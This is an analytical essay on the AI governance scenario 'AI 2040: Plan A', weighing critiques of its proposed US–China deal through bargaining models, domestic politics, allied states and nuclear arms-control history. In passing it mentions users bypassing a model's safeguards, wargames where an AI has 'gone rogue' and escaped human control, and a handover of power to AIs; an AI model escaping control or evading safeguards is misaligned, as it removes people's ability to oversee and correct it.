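The simplest reply to Friedman is that the authors never claimed the deal would happen by default. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who find it unlikely are "correctly noticing" something the authors admit. This answers the cruder criticism that AI 2040: Plan A is a bad forecast, but it doesn't answer Friedman, who had already acknowledged the point. The authors also still have to defend their claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for, because a scenario that assumes adoption is not evidence that adoption is plausible.

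The authors and their allies argue that what is politically possible can change very quickly, and they offer three main examples from outside the scenario as evidence.

The first is Covid. Zvi quotes Dave Kasten, who predicted that events would soon make most reactions to Plan A outdated, as they would have done to opinions in January 2020 about the chance of special unemployment benefits under Trump. Within months, governments had closed businesses and handed out trillions in cash. Zvi thinks he should have foreseen the benefits, because a government that orders people to stay at home for months is likely to provide something like them. His reasoning applies the "what happens next?" question, and it suggests that some political shifts are predictable if one knows what will trigger them.

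Kokotajlo's favourite historical example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Until 1941, the Soviets were nearly allies of Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland. Then Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and the Americans and Soviets were soon planning a war together. Kokotajlo imagines Plan A working more like that alliance, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly calling each other, than like a treaty that both sides sign before going home.

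In the third example, Kokotajlo says the Trump administration went from treating AI regulation as bad, and a licensing system as something devilish, to ordering export controls that stopped the deployment of Anthropic's Claude. News reports mostly support his account. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the White House had signalled a hands-off approach, and that an executive order from early June 2026 gave the government no way to stop a release. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government discovered that users could bypass its safeguards. A letter followed on 12 June, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export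 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The government restricted foreign access to the models but did not ban them. Anthropic took both offline to comply, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. The government reversed course within days, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes a "newfound willingness to exert control over a pivotal industry".

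The restrictions were also brief. The government lifted them on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They applied to one American company, and their legal basis was uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law that raised doubts about whether the government could dictate who uses an AI system.

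This argument from sudden shifts comes closest of the replies to answering Friedman, because it is about adoption. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments would never do such things. Kokotajlo adds that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things for a few years. That seems right, but it should also make the authors less sure of their own predictions.

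The examples are much weaker support for this particular deal. Neither the Covid measures nor the order to Anthropic needed a rival's consent. The wartime alliance did, but the United States still tried to keep its most important new weapon secret from the Soviets, who spied on the Manhattan Project to get it. Plan A would have the two rivals publish most of their AI research from the start. The examples also include only shocks that changed politics. An estimate of how often that happens would also have to count the shocks after which governments did very little.

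Timing is another problem. In all three cases, governments acted after the shock, but Plan A needs them to act before an AI escapes human control. In the group's wargames, players representing the United States and China quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually after an AI has already gone rogue, when it is too late.

Such rapid changes are also a reason to doubt that an agreement would last, since political support that forms within weeks can disappear just as quickly. The alliance of 1941, for example, gave way to the Cold War soon after 1945. Someone who relies on volatile politics to get Plan A adopted has to explain why politics would then stay stable for eleven years.

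In a post that Zvi reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them occurred within some period, both sides would become much more open to slowing down. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the bargain, since people have rushed past many supposed red lines before. Scenario writers could still borrow the list, replacing the vague claim that "politics can change quickly" with named triggers that readers can check.

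### Plans for a crisis

The remaining replies are about why people should write plans. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready determines what happens next. Kokotajlo expects that if humanity succeeds, it will be by muddling through, but he thinks its chances depend heavily on how much it has prepared. Zvi likewise says that better planning for Covid in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone dismissed the idea.

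The events of June 2026 support them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. It cut off allied governments when they were supposed to be using the models for cyberdefence. Zvi argues that governments without good tools will use whatever is available. A ready plan might have given the administration a better tool.

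The need for preparation is a good reason to write AI 2040: Plan A, but it doesn't answer Dave Friedman's question of whether the scenario tests the politics that the plan depends on. It is also a reason to prepare every serious option, including Plan B, Plan S and Friedman's own gradual approach. To decide which of them deserves the most work, a government would want to know which it could adopt when the crisis came.

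Zvi replies to people who say that America or China would never agree with "Not with that attitude." He is partly right, because people can change political conditions, and Kokotajlo hopes that talking about an option can help to get it considered. But advocates need to know how much difference their efforts can make, and the scenario includes no estimate. Zvi also tells the sceptics to find an alternative if they are right. That is fair, and Plan A may be the best plan available even if nobody has tested whether it is politically feasible.

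Zvi also argues that every scenario contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom he quotes, at first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right", then decided that a plan for a very hard problem looks like this. Zvi is right about most details of a story. The exact size of the citizen's dividend in 2035 is almost certainly wrong, but it hardly matters because Plan A could work with many other figures. The plan has no substitute, however, for the American offer or China's consent. Zvi himself says that a good plan should not rely on too many specific pieces of good luck. A reader can apply that standard by asking, for each unlikely event, whether the plan would work without it.

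## What would make a US–China agreement in a scenario believable?

AI 2040: Plan A depends on the United States offering a deal and China accepting it, so its story has to give both governments a reason to sign. The main reason it gives is that leaders in Washington and Beijing come to fear an AI that nobody controls. Friedman grants that both could reasonably fear this, but he thinks the scenario mistakenly treats a shared interest as an "incentive-compatible bargain", meaning terms that each side would rather keep than abandon. Two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who decides what is too dangerous to train and who inspects whose military sites.

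### Fearon's bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon explained how such disagreements can block a deal in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. One obstacle to finding it is that each side has secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff, so the two may expect different results from a war. Another is that a side that will be stronger later cannot commit itself now to not exploiting that strength. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but thought them less important because the parties can usually trade something else to compensate.

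The model applies to AI if racing takes the place of war. Suppose the prize is influence over a world with advanced AI, worth 100 points. The United States expects to win 70 points without a deal, but also to lose 10 through wasted money, the risk of war and the risk of losing control of its own AIs. Racing is therefore worth 60 points to the United States, and it will refuse any deal that gives it less. China expects to win 60 points by racing, not the 30 that the United States expects it to win. After its own loss of 10, China will refuse any deal that gives it less than 50. Together the two countries need at least 110 points, so no division of 100 is acceptable to both.

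Now suppose the danger grows until each side loses 20 points if there is no deal. The United States will then settle for 50, and China will concede up to 60. Any American share from 50 to 60 lies in the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement.

A range exists when the gap between the two forecasts is no larger than the sum of the two costs. Here the gap is 30 points, and the costs add up to 20 in the first case and 40 in the second, so a range exists only in the second. The table shows variations on this example.

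| Situation | US needs at least | China concedes at most | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal costs each side 10 | 60 | 50 | No deal exists |
| No deal costs each side 15 | 55 | 55 | One possible deal |
| No deal costs each side 20 | 50 | 60 | Range of 50 to 60 |
| No deal costs the US 30 and China 10 | 40 | 50 | Range of 40 to 50 |
| No deal costs each side 10, but both expect the US to win 70 | 60 | 80 | Range of 60 to 80 |
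| No deal costs each side 20, and the deal itself costs each side 5 | 55 | 55 | One possible deal |

In the fourth row, only the United States is badly frightened. There is still a range of deals both sides would accept, but all of them give the United States half or less, because the more frightened side concedes more. In the fifth row, the danger is no greater than at the start, and a range exists because the two sides agree about who is winning. The last row is the most awkward for Plan A, because inspectors, exposed secrets and data centres in foreign countries make a deal less attractive and can remove most of the range that the fear of racing created.

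The two countries' forecasts seem to differ at present. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that as long as they do, and don't take loss of control seriously, they probably won't want a deal. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, thinks the Chinese leaders may be right to be confident. The critic estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists areas where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and transformers.

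Kokotajlo replied to the critic that a China that was catching up would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. That is true, but it doesn't help in the model, because if both forecasts of the American share fall by 10 points, the range moves down by 10 points without getting wider. The range widens only if fear increases or the forecasts move closer together.

The scenario relies on the second as well as the first. Kokotajlo expects China to realise eventually that America's advantage in computing power will keep it ahead. If both sides then expect the United States to win 70 points, China would gladly accept a tie, even if it did not fear AI. The United States would accept one only if going without a deal reduced its expected 70 points by at least 20. So in the world that Plan A describes, which ends in something close to an enforced tie, the hard part is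 explaining why Washington is so frightened. Kokotajlo seems to agree. When 80,000 Hours asked which country was less likely to end up wanting a deal, he had no strong opinion but leaned towards the United States, because it is in the lead.

### What each side gains and gives up

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | A check on Chinese projects, more time for safety work, a guaranteed lead in computing power | American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, protection from an American superintelligence |
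| Gives up | Its lead in algorithms, the chance to win outright, the privacy of its research centres | The chance to overtake in computing power, the secrecy of its own research, some of the Party's freedom of action |

Friedman thinks these terms cannot satisfy both governments, because the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Zvi cites two commentators who largely agree. One of them, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that enshrines American superiority. Zvi concludes that if Yishan is right, there is probably no deal both sides would accept, and that even a very wise American government would need a lot in return for equality.

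Kokotajlo calls the United States giving up its lead in algorithms "a serious concession to China", and says this is part of why China might accept. In exchange, the United States locks in some of its advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo hasn't claimed that the published terms are the right ones. Anyone who finds them too generous can propose a harsher version, and in the "horse trading" before a deal, the two sides can add and remove terms until both are content.

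This is Fearon's answer to indivisible prizes, and it's reasonable. The two countries could trade items on the LessWrong critic's list, since a country that leads in robots and electricity need not lead in chips to feel secure. But such trades can only produce an agreement if there is already a range of deals that both sides would accept. The only concession to America that Kokotajlo describes is a guaranteed lead in computing power, and Yishan expects China to refuse concessions of that kind.

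Kokotajlo also argues that Americans who care mainly about beating China should worry about who controls a superintelligence. They want the United States to win because it is a democracy, but whoever commands a superintelligence could become its dictator. Almost everyone outside the leading companies and the White House has reason to fear this, and everyone has reason to fear a war started by a rival about to lose. He admits that the hardest people to persuade are the president and the chief executives, who might be tempted to race and take control themselves. This is a problem for the plan because the president has to make the offer.

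Better information might not win over Beijing either. The scenario assumes that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they see how much is at stake. Friedman replies that the leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits their military. For them, the loss from the deal in the last row of the first table could be far more than 5 points.

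### The commitment problem

So far the example has treated power as fixed. Plan A would change it, because a country that reads its rival's research catches up.

Suppose the two governments sign a deal that gives the United States 55 points, inside the range of 50 to 60. The Americans share their algorithms, and two years later both sides expect a new race to end 50–50. If racing still costs each side 20 points, a race is now worth 30 to the United States, down from 50. China can therefore ask for new terms, and the Americans would do better to accept as little as 30 than to walk away.

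The Americans can foresee this before they sign. If they expect to be pushed below 50, they should refuse, even though a lasting 55 would suit both sides. The commitment problem is that no court can hold China to a promise never to reopen the terms, even if the promise is sincere.

A guaranteed American lead in computing power would make the shift smaller. If a new race would still end 60–40, the Americans could be pushed no lower than 40. The kill switches are of limited help because China would keep everything it had learned. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence already takes much of what American companies know. If so, the United States would give up less by sharing algorithms, but the offer would also give China less reason to sign.

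Negotiators can also share in steps small enough that no single one tempts the other side to reopen the deal. This approach fits Friedman's preference for reversible concessions, except that nobody can take back an algorithm once it has been shared.

A related problem can stop a deal even when both governments want one. Kokotajlo points out that smuggled chips may end up where the Chinese government doesn't know about them. China then couldn't prove to the United States that it wasn't hiding them. He therefore favors either properly enforcing US export controls or repealing them. He says it matters more for a deal that China knows where its own chips are than that the United States does.

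### Who settles a dispute?

The LessWrong critic argues that the deal in Plan A is incomplete because the scenario explains in detail how each country could monitor the other and wreck its data centres, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want it banned. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the scenario continues: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

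The critic argues that an agreement is supposed to leave the parties less to fight about. Before giving a rival that much power over its economy, a government would want to know what happens between a complaint and the destruction of its data centres. The critic suspects this procedure is missing because any version that suited one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other. If only two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give others the deciding vote.

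In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well, though he would welcome a proposal for a better institution. He argued that even without one, transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a great improvement on the present. The critic responded that the missing structure was itself an obstacle to adoption, because a leader who signed would exchange a vague risk from AI for a definite risk from a rival, who might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI.

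The critic is right about adoption, and Kokotajlo's answer mostly concerns whether the plan would work once in force. However, the critic's model of a good procedure is the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, and rival powers usually accept less than that when their security is at stake. Arms-control treaties have tended to set up commissions where the parties talk without a judge. This can be enough because the treaty itself sets the main rule, such as a limit on missiles. In Plan A, governments have to write new rules every year as AI changes, so the procedure matters much more.

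### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to make much smaller agreements about AI. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both measures in almost the same terms but called the subject artificial intelligence.

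Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

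None of this gives either side much power over the other, which is probably why they could agree to it. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

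Friedman's July essay listed steps he thought worthwhile, including crisis hotlines, shared evaluations of dangerous capabilities and human control over nuclear decisions. Events since then look much like his list. A supporter of Plan A could fairly call these events first steps, but a scenario that begins with them still has to explain how the two countries would get from agreements that leave the balance of power alone to one that changes it.

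### Getting a deal through Washington and Beijing

Governments don't bargain as single actors, although they do in the model. Friedman objects that Plan A's president wins an election and then quickly compels the AI companies, reorganises the data centres and binds the country for a decade. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and states influence where power stations can go. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

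A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement or a political commitment, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. Such a deal is easier to sign but also easier for the next president to leave. It is harder for a president to give orders to companies without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The court also ruled in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property for which the government owes compensation. An order to publish a leading company's training methods would surely bring a similar claim. Congress could overcome both obstacles by passing a law and providing a great deal of money, but the scenario would then have to include a Congress willing to do both.

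Private ownership of superintelligence wouldn't necessarily rule out a US–China agreement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post thought it might, arguing that a government would hardly leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was dangerous enough to justify an agreement, and would have no reason for one if it didn't. But from 1988, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah under an arms-control treaty, and the United States didn't have to nationalise the plant.

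Friedman argues more generally that fear alone doesn't give governments state capacity, the ability to carry out a particular task. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies and building quickly. It is much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure about sites with military links, and limits on the Party's discretion that outsiders would find credible. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise but finds it hard to direct industry. Friedman reads Plan A as giving each country the strengths of both.

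*Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about a different proposal, a treaty designed by the campaign group ControlAI. The post argues that the treaty would probably struggle in China because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. A one-party state can accept inspectors, as the Soviet Union did when it let them count missiles at listed sites, but Plan A would have the Chinese Communist Party publish what its most advanced laboratories are doing.

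Congress is working on AI legislation, but American law is still far from Plan A. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills that passed committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December, three serious bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Plan A's first principle because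 it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

### Domestic politics before a deal

Richard Ngo thinks the scenario is wrong to start from the conflict between the two countries. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both of them well before superintelligence, which would make both governments cautious for domestic reasons. He expects Republicans to fear censorship by AI, Democrats to fear the power of technology billionaires, and the Chinese Communist Party to worry about what ordinary people could do with powerful AI. He points out that even during the Cold War, domestic quarrels often mattered more to Americans than keeping up with the Soviets. He also worries that a plan built around distrust makes racing seem normal and trust seem naive.

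If Ngo is right, the bargaining model needs a different starting point, because a government that slows AI down to protect itself at home doesn't need concessions from a rival to do so. A deal could then just record what both governments were already doing.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he is sympathetic to this criticism and that the scenario is "too DC-brained". It assumes that the United States can't regulate until China does, although much of the American public already wants regulation whatever China does. As a first step, he suggested requiring AI companies to devote about 80 per cent of their computing budget to serving customers and 20 per cent to research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guessed that this might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent and would need little government capacity to enforce. He thought China would catch up only a little, because so much of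 its progress comes from copying American advances.

Zvi defends the original framing. People in Washington talk about a race, and he thinks most of them would dismiss a scenario that ignored this. Trump's remark about guardrails supports Zvi, but the three bills support Ngo, because they would set up an American regulator without waiting for a treaty. Regulating first seems more believable, because it puts a law, an agency and trained inspectors in place before the president makes an offer. But a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in a negotiation. Regulating first works best if Kokotajlo is right that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones.

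### Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries

Taiwan and the Netherlands would have bargaining power of their own because of their place in the chip supply chain. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes such places as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman expects these states, along with South Korea, Japan and the European Union, to bargain hard over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits.

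Taiwan's consent would be the hardest to explain. Plan A would send American and Chinese auditors into chip factories, so Taiwan would have to admit officials of a government that claims the island as its territory. Taiwan's leaders also value the chip industry partly because it gives other countries a reason to defend them. They would probably ask the United States for a security guarantee in return, and China might well leave the talks if they got one. The Netherlands has less at stake and has already restricted exports to China under American pressure. Its consent would be easier to explain, but a believable scenario would still have to include what the Dutch got in return.

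Kokotajlo says the two governments would consult others from the start. He concedes that the authors "sort of handwave" over how the negotiations go and how much power each country ends up with.

### The Baruch Plan and the INF Treaty

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Inspectors would have free access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and said the Americans should destroy their bombs first. It abstained when the United Nations commission voted that December, and the plan was never adopted.

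Both sides had seen the danger at Hiroshima, but they disagreed about what would happen without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but they tested one in 1949. The order of the steps also created a commitment problem. The Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would not disarm in exchange for only a promise.

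Kokotajlo sees a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that favours an AI deal. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers. If leaders came to believe this, having no deal would be far worse for the leading country than it was for the United States in 1946.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. When Ronald Reagan first proposed eliminating such missiles in 1981, many people thought the offer was propaganda. The Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Those missiles could hit Soviet targets within minutes, which gave the Soviets a stronger reason to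 make a deal. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted to reduce military spending.

The treaty is encouraging for Plan A. An offer that looked hopeless became law within seven years, a secretive one-party state let foreign inspectors in, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Other countries had to cooperate too. Those that hosted the missiles agreed to inspections, and West Germany promised to scrap 72 missiles of its own. Less encouragingly, when the Soviets accepted very intrusive inspections, the Americans reduced their own demands, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors roaming around American facilities.

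The INF Treaty was also a much easier bargain. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so giving up one class of missile hardly changed who would be stronger later. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, objects to any such comparison, arguing that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industrial base behind it, including chips, factories, energy and talent. Plan A answers, correctly, that chips can be counted, but no country's economy depended on medium-range missiles. Plan A would use inspection methods like those of 1987 for stakes closer to those of 1946, and in its scenario China accepts in the same year the president makes the offer.

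### Questions for a scenario writer

For an agreement in a scenario to count as explained, the story has to answer these questions before anyone signs:

- What does each government expect to happen if it refuses, and what has led it to expect that?
- How much does each fear having no deal, and does this include the leaders who would gain most from winning the race?
- Why does each prefer these terms to refusing, after counting what the inspections and disclosures would cost it?
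- Which terms would change who is stronger in five years, who has to act first, and what protects the side that becomes weaker?
- Who decides when the two governments disagree about a new technique, and what can they do short of destroying each other's data centres?
- Which laws give the president the necessary power over companies, who votes for them, and what happens when a company sues?
- What would the Chinese Party-state have to reveal, and which officials would lose by it?
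- What do Taiwan, the Netherlands and the countries that host data centres get, and does the deal survive if one of them says no?

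## What is an aspirational design exercise good for, and how should it be labelled?

A plan may still be worth writing even if its authors can't answer all of those questions. Friedman calls AI 2040: Plan A "an aspirational design exercise, not a plausible geopolitical scenario". He means this as a criticism, but a design exercise can teach people a good deal about a plan that governments will probably never adopt.

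### What an unlikely plan can still show

Writing out a whole plan can show whether its parts fit together. Séb Krier, an AI policy commentator, doubts that this is much of a test. He argues that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, and that the detail can make the story look more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Plan A team replied that coherence is very hard to achieve. They often wrote up an idea they liked, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two.

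Outsiders can't count the contradictions the team removed, but they can look at the remaining problems, several of which Larsen lists. For example, the plan doesn't settle whether the United States and China should ban AI superweapons. A ban could let a government that cheats gain a military advantage by building one in secret, but without a ban the two countries could end up in an arms race that destroys the planet. The plan also limits the number of robots through tradable permits, but the team has no unit for robots that works as well as computing speed does for chips.

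Working backwards from the outcome also shows what people would have to build early, as the team found with verification technology. Larsen says work on refitting existing data centres is partly under way, and he wants faster progress on ways to audit an AI project without exposing its secrets.

A design exercise also describes where a plan ends up, and some readers will find they don't want that outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, people hand AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government by about 2040. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many people were "really freaked out" by what he called the transhumanist ending, and that part of him wishes the team had left it out. He hopes these readers will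 work out what they want instead.

That seems the right attitude, but the team didn't follow it fully. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved the division of outer space into an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctioning galaxies too weird. The policymakers who would have to choose the plan therefore see less of where it leads than anyone who reads the supplements.

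Finally, a finished design provides a benchmark for rival plans. Larsen has asked for rival scenarios, including a halt to frontier AI, arms-control limits on chips, and an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also wants scenarios for plans that he considers worse than Plan A but that governments could adopt more easily. Those may be the most useful, since they would show how much of Plan A's benefit remains in a version that is politically easier to adopt. One option is to filter the research that companies publish instead of requiring them to publish nearly everything.

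### Three ways to handle a political precondition

In the 2022 blog post *What success looks like*, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketched six short stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well. They wanted to find out what a good outcome might look like and which actions could make it more likely. In the fifth story, people in China and the West become much more worried about AI during the 2020s because of lethal AI failures, alarming autonomous weapons and a consensus among computer scientists. After some discussions among great powers, "it is agreed" that they must prevent hasty or secret development.

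The sentence presents the agreement as already made, without describing what anyone offered or gave up to reach it. Hobbhahn and colleagues do add that the scenario only works if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can keep the others in check. They state this precondition openly but don't estimate how likely it is, although they comment on the likelihood of most of the other stories. In the third story, an AI at a finance firm crashes the stock market and governments respond with strict rules. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this somewhat unlikely because they find it implausible that governments would jointly and effectively regulate such a useful technology. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to the fifth story.

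The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, held a worldbuilding contest in the same year. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where human-level AI had existed for at least five years and the future looked bright. The rules fixed much of the politics. The United States, the European Union and China had kept a steady if uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars. Entrants wrote a timeline leading to this world and explained how it had avoided arms races.

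Because all entrants worked under the same conditions, the judges could compare the worlds fairly, and no entrant could present the peace as a finding. But someone who tried to write the timeline and concluded that the balance would collapse could not report this in an entry and could only choose not to enter.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth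 about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and check compliance partly by interviewing the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for this treaty does not yet exist. They call the treaty an end goal, and an appendix sets out stages that lead to it from the present. Separating the design from its politics lets a reader judge whether the treaty would work without first believing that anyone will sign it. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient today but that advances in AI would weaken it, so it may no longer work if the political will arrives late.

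Still, they sometimes write as if political will were a single thing that governments either have or lack. A government might be willing to count chips but not to let foreigners question its scientists. Stages can help, but only if governments have a reason to agree to each one, since a government can stop after completing the second.

Plan A and the MIRI treaty differ in many ways. For example, Plan A would make most AI research public, while the treaty would ban much of it. But both would require inspectors to find the world's AI chips and tell whether a data centre was running old models or training new ones. A government that hasn't chosen between the plans, or expects neither to happen soon, could still start on both tasks. People can only find such overlaps when more than one group has written out its plan in detail.

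### Ngo's critique: selective optimism

Richard Ngo published the most detailed criticism of how Plan A mixes its aims with its expectations. The AI Futures Project had paid him as a part-time consultant for the previous year, mostly to criticise drafts, and asked him to write up his remaining objections to accompany the launch. The project didn't review what he wrote, but Ngo warns readers not to treat him as fully unbiased.

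He describes AI 2040 as an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. He likes that this format can convey many details of a good future and show how they fit together. But a reader can't tell which details the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism.

His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one they chose because it would be easy to win support for. Ngo wants a far slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover comes a year later. He thinks most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change so quickly, even if the experts were confident. He also suspects that a coordinated handover would leave the decision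 to international regulators instead of the citizens of each country. The authors might agree and reply that nothing slower or more democratic is feasible. But an optimistic forecast leaves out both what its authors consider implausible and what they consider undesirable, so readers can't tell why an option is missing.

Ngo's other complaint is about politics. He thinks that deciding how optimistic to make an optimistic forecast is an inherently political choice. The story describes five centuries of progress in five years to reassure readers that a slowdown wouldn't feel slow. Ngo doubts that anyone wants progress that fast, including people who oppose slowing AI down. He fears that the authors have helped to make better outcomes look politically impossible, because opponents can now portray even committed safety advocates as wanting rapid progress. He advised the authors to remove every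 date after the deal, but they put one in the title, and he worries that many people will hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by 2040.

The argument about missing options is hard to answer. The argument about politics is more speculative, because Ngo gives no evidence that Plan A has changed what anyone considers possible, and Plan A also presents a full halt as a serious alternative. Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance. Plan A forecasts superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes, which makes 2040 a long delay, while Ngo expects a much more gradual change, so the same date seems hasty to him.

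His point about speed has some support. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers the economist Tyler Cowen triple-digit growth in the 2030s, when Cowen might have asked only for double digits. A reader could reasonably wonder whether this growth is a goal, an expectation or a sales pitch.

### Kokotajlo's rule and the citizen's dividend

Kokotajlo replies with his rule that everything except the key recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments carried them out. In their response to Krier, the authors say they wrote the supplement on assumptions partly to make the difference clearer. They consider some blurring inherent in the format, but argue that other formats are worse because they let writers avoid making real claims about the future, which is a fair criticism of many policy papers.

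The rule settles cases such as China's acceptance, but economic growth is harder to classify. Very fast growth is a prediction about what AI could do, yet governments in the story also limit growth to one doubling a year, so the speed is partly their choice. A reader would need to know whether that limit is a recommendation or just a prediction.

The citizen's dividend, which Kokotajlo calls a grey area, is a better test. Hamamoto reports that in 2032 an American adult receives $45,000 and a person abroad receives $1,200 on average, a ratio of about 38 to 1. By 2035, the payment abroad is $9,000, but the ratio has roughly tripled to about 111 to 1, although Kokotajlo would eventually like the gap to close.

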